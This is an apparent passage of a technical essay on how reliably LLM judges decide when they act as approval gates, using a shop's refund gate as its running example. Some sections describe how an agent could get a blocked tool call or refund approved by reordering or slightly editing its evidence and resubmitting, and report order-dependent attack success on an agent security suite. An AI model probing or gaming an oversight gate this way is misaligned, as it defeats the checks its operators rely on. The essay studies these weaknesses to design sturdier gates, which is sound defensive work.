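The value is 0 if every case gets the same decision and 1 if the three decisions are equally common. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.56, whereas the right answers would score 0.94. A low value is only a warning, because a good refund gate will also give nearly all of the shop's customers the same decision if nearly all of them are honest.

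Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.11. The 95% interval runs from −0.49 to 0.31, so more consistent models could in general be moderately less accurate or somewhat more accurate. The 21 results come from only nine models, and two of the results rest on two cases each. Khatchadourian estimates that a test would need at least 611 combinations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation this small. He concedes that he found no evidence of a relationship, which does not show that there is none.

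He still takes the result as support for measuring consistency and accuracy separately. That advice is sound, but one model that is perfectly consistent and mostly wrong is enough to justify it without the correlation. A smaller error is that he calls his interval of 63% to 100% for eight agreeing runs a Wilson interval, when the 63% limit comes from the exact method.

Consistency and accuracy are not completely unrelated. If every claim has exactly one right decision, two runs can differ only when at least one of them is wrong. The average error rate $e$ is therefore at least half the pairwise disagreement $D$:

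$$e \ge \frac{D}{2}$$

In the invented test of five refund claims, pairs of runs disagreed 11% of the time. That was enough to show, before staff marked any decisions, that at least 5.5% of them were wrong. In fact 26% were wrong, largely because in all ten runs the gate paid for the machine that the customer had dropped. Repeated runs can prove that a gate makes mistakes, but a gate whose runs always agree can still make any number of them.

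Khatchadourian nevertheless argues that determinism should come before accuracy. He says nobody can validate the accuracy of an agent that is right 75% of the time but consistent on only half of its cases, because it may later behave differently than it did in the test. This is a good point about individual decisions, but average accuracy can still be measured. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims once each and 75% of the decisions are right. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, whether repeated runs would produce mistakes on the same claims or on different ones.

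His other argument is that a bank examiner may ask to see the same decision again. He relies partly on American guidance from 2011, which regulators have since replaced with a text that excludes generative AI. Although he doesn't recommend deploying models that are right 30% of the time, he suggests small, consistent models as candidates for money-laundering checks. The most consistent one he tested with its tools did worse on compliance alerts than dismissing every alert would have.

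Requiring a minimum of both accuracy and consistency makes more sense than prioritizing one. The shop can stabilize an accurate but inconsistent judge by storing its first decisions or taking a majority vote. It has no similar way to make a consistently wrong judge accurate, although consistent mistakes are easier to find and to correct with a written rule.

### Details that nobody varied

A repeated-run test holds the state fixed, so it cannot show how anything in that state affects the result. Suppose the gate shows its judge the customer's message before the courier's note in every run, and every run returns allow. If the note came first, the judge might rate the claim implausible every time. Either test would show perfect agreement, so the shop would not learn that the order mattered.

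Bounite and Iklassov call a detail like this content-free state, because it says nothing about the request. They require that it have no influence on the decision, a property they call decision noninterference. For every request $c$, every decision $d$ and any two values $n$ and $n'$ of the detail,

$$\Pr(d \mid c, n) = \Pr(d \mid c, n')$$

If the gate is deterministic, the two decisions must be identical. But determinism and noninterference are different properties. A gate that tosses a coin for every claim isn't deterministic, but it satisfies noninterference because the order of the evidence doesn't affect the toss. A gate that pays whenever the courier's note comes first violates noninterference, even though it is deterministic if the order counts as part of the input.

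They found an example in Agent Security Bench, the suite of attacks on agents discussed earlier. The suite stores the names of an agent's tools, including one from the attacker, in a Python collection that has no fixed order. The order depends on a random number called the hash seed, which normally changes each time the program starts. With the same seed on the same server, each of seven agents repeated its results on all 400 attacks. When the seed changed, an average of 14.2% of the results for the model Llama-3.1-8B changed, with a maximum of 17% between any two seeds.

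The order of the tools almost certainly caused the variation between seeds. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, the result never differed. Sorting the tools alphabetically removed the variation but introduced a bias. The names of the attackers' tools all begin with a capital letter, and capitals sort before lowercase letters, so those tools came first in the list. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B then succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 30% when the list was reversed.

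The order of the input also affects a gate's decisions, as the researchers found in their experiment with seven judges and 98 proposed tool calls from τ²-bench conversations. Each judge received a packet with the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and could allow the call, block it or ask the user. Some runs repeated an identical packet, while others shuffled its parts without changing their content.

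| Judge | Proposals whose decision changed between identical repeats | Proposals whose decision changed between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 98 | 7 of 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 98 | 17 of 98 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 of 97 | 25 of 98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 of 98 | 64 of 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 98 | 87 of 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 98 | 88 of 98 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 98 | 89 of 98 |

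Repeating an identical packet changed few decisions, but reordering the evidence changed six judges' decisions on 17% to 91% of the proposals, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's on 7%. Mistral-Nemo-12B never changed its decision on a repeated packet, yet reordering affected it the most.

The columns are not fully comparable, because most judges saw eleven orders and far fewer repeats, while Gemini 3.8 Flash saw only seven orders. In a pairwise comparison, two random orders led to different decisions in 3% to 47% of cases, depending on the judge. For the six judges other than Gemini 3.8 Flash, two identical packets led to different decisions in at most 2.8% of cases.

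The order matters for security because whoever submits a request often assembles the evidence. Of the proposals that each of those six judges did not allow in the standard order, between 71% and 86% were allowed in at least one random order. An agent could exploit this without understanding the judge, by shuffling its evidence and trying again. The gate could not match the new request to a stored decision unless it first put the evidence in a standard order.

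However, nobody had marked the right decision for the 98 proposals, so the experiment measures only whether judges are consistent. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes that a different order happened to correct.

### Asking in several secret orders

Bounite and Iklassov propose a gate that asks its judge about the same request in several orders:

1. The shop draws three secret keys, which are long random numbers, and uses the same keys for every request.
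2. The gate writes each request in a standard form that ignores the order in which the evidence arrived, and derives an identifier from the result.
3. Each key determines one order of the evidence. The gate computes a number for every piece of evidence from the key, the identifier and the content of that piece, then lists the pieces from the smallest number to the largest.
4. The gate asks the judge once for each order.
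5. If all three answers agree, the gate returns that decision. If not, it abstains, which means that it denies the request or escalates it to a human.

For key $k$, request identifier $c$ and piece of evidence $i$, the number is

$$h_i = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(\mathrm{HMAC}(k, c),\, i\big)$$

where HMAC is a standard way to compute a hash that nobody can predict without the key.

The keys must stay secret so that an agent can't work out which piece of evidence the judge will see first. They must also stay the same, because new keys for every submission would let an agent resubmit a request until it drew three favourable orders. The gate derives the identifier itself because an agent that supplied its own could get new orders by changing it.

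With a deterministic judge, the decision then depends only on the request's content and the shop's keys. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, the gate still has to store its first decision and return it when the same request arrives again.

To measure the effect, the researchers drew two separate sets of orders for each proposal from the recorded answers and compared the resulting decisions. They counted a conflict when both sets produced a decision and the decisions differed. The last column is for a simpler gate, which puts the evidence in one standard order and queries the judge once.

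| Judge | Conflicts, one random order | Conflicts, three orders that must agree | Abstentions, three orders | Standard order disagrees with most random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 1% | 38% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 1% | 65% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 1% | 57% | 26% |
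| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 2% | 57% | 48% |

Conflicts fall from between 3% and 47% to at most 2%, but the gate abstains on 5% to 65% of the proposals. Much of the improvement comes from the abstentions themselves, since a gate that always abstains never contradicts itself. If a judge allows a request in a share $q$ of all orders and blocks it in the rest, the probability of a conflict falls from

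$$2q(1-q) \quad\text{to}\quad 2q^3(1-q)^3$$

For $q = 0.9$, the conflict rate falls from 18% to 0.15%, and the gate abstains 27% of the time. For $q = 0.5$, the conflict rate falls from 50% to 3%, and the gate abstains 75% of the time.

The team also ran the gate live with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, submitting each proposal in two orders. The gate gave the same result for both orders on all 98 proposals, while the judge on its own gave different decisions on 41. The gate abstained about half the time.

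A simple sort needs a third as many judge calls as the gate with three orders and never causes an abstention. It also solves the security problem that the experiment revealed, because the agent no longer chooses the order. But it locks in whatever the judge decides in that one order. On 48% of the proposals, the decision with Mistral-Nemo-12B differed from the one that most other orders produced, and nothing in the output would have warned the shop. The gate with three orders makes this kind of instability visible by abstaining.

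The shop could combine the two methods. Before launch, it could test several judges on many orderings of the evidence and choose one that rarely changes its decision. In live use, it could sort the evidence and ask the judge once, or perhaps use three orderings for large refunds. With the weaker judges in the table, using three orderings would send so many claims to staff that a better judge would be cheaper.

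Neither method works against an agent that can edit its evidence. A trivial change, such as one extra word in the reason, gives the request a new identifier and three new orderings. If a judge allows a forbidden request in half of all orderings, it will allow the request in all three with a probability of $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If each edit is an independent draw, an agent that makes 20 edits has a 93% chance of at least one approval. A limit on attempts per customer order would still help.

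### The same policy in other words

The judge's instructions are another part of the state that stays fixed throughout a test. Someone at the shop will eventually tidy them up, perhaps by moving the exceptions to the top, without meaning to change the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how such edits affect judges that read the record of an agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe.

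They had a language model rewrite a safety policy with six criteria. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some used synonyms, and some moved the exceptions. Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as how strong the obligation was and which exceptions applied. The study kept a rewrite of these kinds only if all three people agreed that none of the points had changed. It also ran the original policy three times at temperature 0, to find out how often the verdict changed without any rewrite. The effect of a rewrite is the difference:

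$$\Delta = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a rerun})$$

As a control, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from unsafe to safe.

| Judge | Changed on a rerun | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites | Extra changes from moving exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
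| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |

A team that chose its judge by repeated runs alone would pick Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, the two judges that equivalent rewrites affected most. The two judges with the least stable reruns showed no clear effect from rewriting. Stable reruns therefore don't rule out sensitivity to wording, though five judges are too few to establish that stable judges are generally sensitive to it.

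The judges Weng and colleagues tested responded more strongly to changes in a policy's meaning than to changes in its arrangement, though some responded to both. The lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, all but one of them in the expected direction, while equivalent rewrites added at most 7.6% overall. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that most judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to real ones.

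The rewrites may also not have been equivalent. One original clause forbids an agent to share private information without verified authorisation. The version that puts the exception first begins by saying that sharing is acceptable once somebody has verified the authorisation. The original contains no express permission, so a judge might reasonably read the new clause as slightly more lenient. The researchers reply that the order of clauses doesn't imply priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy.

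The effect also appeared in clear cases, where human labels agreed under both a strict and a lenient standard. For the four smaller judges, equivalent rewrites of the policy changed between 2.7% and 6.5% more of these verdicts than reruns did, excluding replies the software couldn't read. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called its behaviour unsafe in every run under the original policy and safe after a rewrite moved the exception. The researchers present this as a failure caused by the rewrite, but the repeated "unsafe" verdict seems to be wrong.

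These judges assessed finished records instead of single actions, so the percentages for a gate could be different. The effect of rewriting also depends on the policy. When the team repeated the study with a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least affected of the four smaller judges to the most affected. The shop can therefore learn little from published figures and has to test several wordings of its own instructions. If two wordings that its staff consider equivalent produce different decisions on a claim, that claim probably needs a written rule or a human.

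### Runs on the same server

The confidence limits for repeated runs assume that the runs are independent, but runs made minutes apart often share hidden conditions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault from August 2025 that sent some requests for its Claude models to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server.

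Suppose a tester had sent 100 requests in that hour. If the service had routed each one independently, the chance that none went to a faulty server would have been $0.84^{100}$, or about one in 37 million. If it had sent all 100 to the server that handled the first, the chance would have been 84%. The tester would then probably have seen no problem, and 900 more runs on the same server would not have made one any more likely to appear.

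A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information dependent runs contain. Suppose the shop makes $N$ runs in sessions of $m$ runs each, and the results within a session have correlation $\rho$. For estimating an average, the runs are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten sessions of 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 runs are worth about 92. If all the runs in a session always agree, they are worth ten.

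When no decision changes, the shop can't estimate $\rho$ because there is no variation to analyse. Counting sessions instead of runs is then safer. Ten sessions without a change give an upper limit of 26% on the share of sessions in which the gate would decide differently, even if each session contained 100 runs.

Testers can check for some kinds of dependence between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed five runs per programming problem, all from one batch job at a provider. If neighbouring runs had shared conditions, they should have agreed more often than other pairs. On problems with mixed results, neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for other pairs, so there was no sign of shared conditions. But the preprint notes that this check would miss a slow drift over the hours of the job. It would also miss a stored reply that the provider returned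 for all five runs, which would look like perfect repeatability.

Two servers can give very different results even when each one gives the same results on every run. Bounite and Iklassov ran an agent on InjecAgent, another suite of security tests, using two copies of the same serving software with identical settings. Repeated runs on one copy always gave the same results, but the two copies differed on up to 116 of 397 cases, or 29%. One copy had prepared its calculations from scratch, and the other had loaded them from a file. The researchers suspect this made the copies round numbers differently, but did not confirm it.

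Such differences do not always occur. In another of their experiments, three agents gave exactly the same results on a different machine four days later. Testing on only one machine could not have distinguished these cases. A shop with six copies of its gate should run the test on all six and repeat it after every restart, because restarting can change how the software prepares its calculations.

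### Other days

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) similarly argues that an estimate from one hour may be wrong for another day, even with the same model version, settings and prompt. Spreading the queries over a longer period doesn't fully solve this, because the result averages over changing behaviour. The shop should therefore report results by day and hour as well as in total.

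There is some evidence of stability. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated a data analysis task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. The service answered faster at the weekend, presumably because it had fewer users. The average quality of the results stayed about the same, although individual results may still have changed.

The date can also affect a model. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed the date in the instructions that software gives a model before the user's request. Moving it by one day changed a median of 4.3% of the results on standard tests of skills such as coding and following instructions. Changing only the batch size had about the same effect, at 4.2%. If the refund gate's software adds today's date to the judge's prompt, Tuesday's runs use a different prompt from Wednesday's, and repeating runs within one day cannot show whether the date affects the decision.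 The shop should remove the date if the judge doesn't need it. If it does, perhaps to check a return deadline, the test should include several dates for which the right decision is the same.

### After an update

All these tests cover one version of the model. If the provider replaces it, the earlier runs are not reliable evidence of how the new version will behave, however many of them agreed. A deterministic gate may then switch to a different decision on the same input and repeat it just as consistently.

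A company may not notice when its provider replaces a model. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers change a model's weights, its safety rules and the software that runs it while customers keep using the same address. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a company uses may then differ from the one named in its compliance documents.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) investigated how common this is. Its authors queried 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, each time requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. They flagged a change only when their measure of the shift rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. They generally couldn't check their detections against a record of real changes,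 so some may have other causes. A change in the serving software could also shift the probabilities without a change to the model, but the shop would still need to repeat its tests.

The refund gate's owner could use the same method if the provider reveals these probabilities. Suppose the judge has rated the cracked water tank claim 90% likely to be plausible, within a tenth of a percentage point, every day for a month. If the figure is 84% one morning, something has changed, but comparing decisions alone would miss it because the decision is still "allow".

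Once the shop suspects an update, it can run its marked claims again. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the decision of version $t$ on request $x$. A value above zero may mean that the new version corrected a mistake, but staff should still look at the claims whose decisions changed. If a gate's decisions vary between runs, the shop has to compare the value with the rerun floor.

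A small set of test claims can easily miss an update. If a new version changes the decision on 2% of claims, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Running the same 50 claims every morning doesn't improve the odds if the gate is deterministic, because the result is the same each time. The shop should therefore keep some claims fixed, so that it can compare versions, and add new ones regularly.

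*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that companies block an update until it has passed their tests. This works if the provider announces the new version and keeps the old one available during testing. If the provider switches versions without notice, the gate will already be using the new one before the shop can test it. Until the tests are complete, the shop can still deny refunds under the written rules and send to a human every claim that would otherwise go to the judge.
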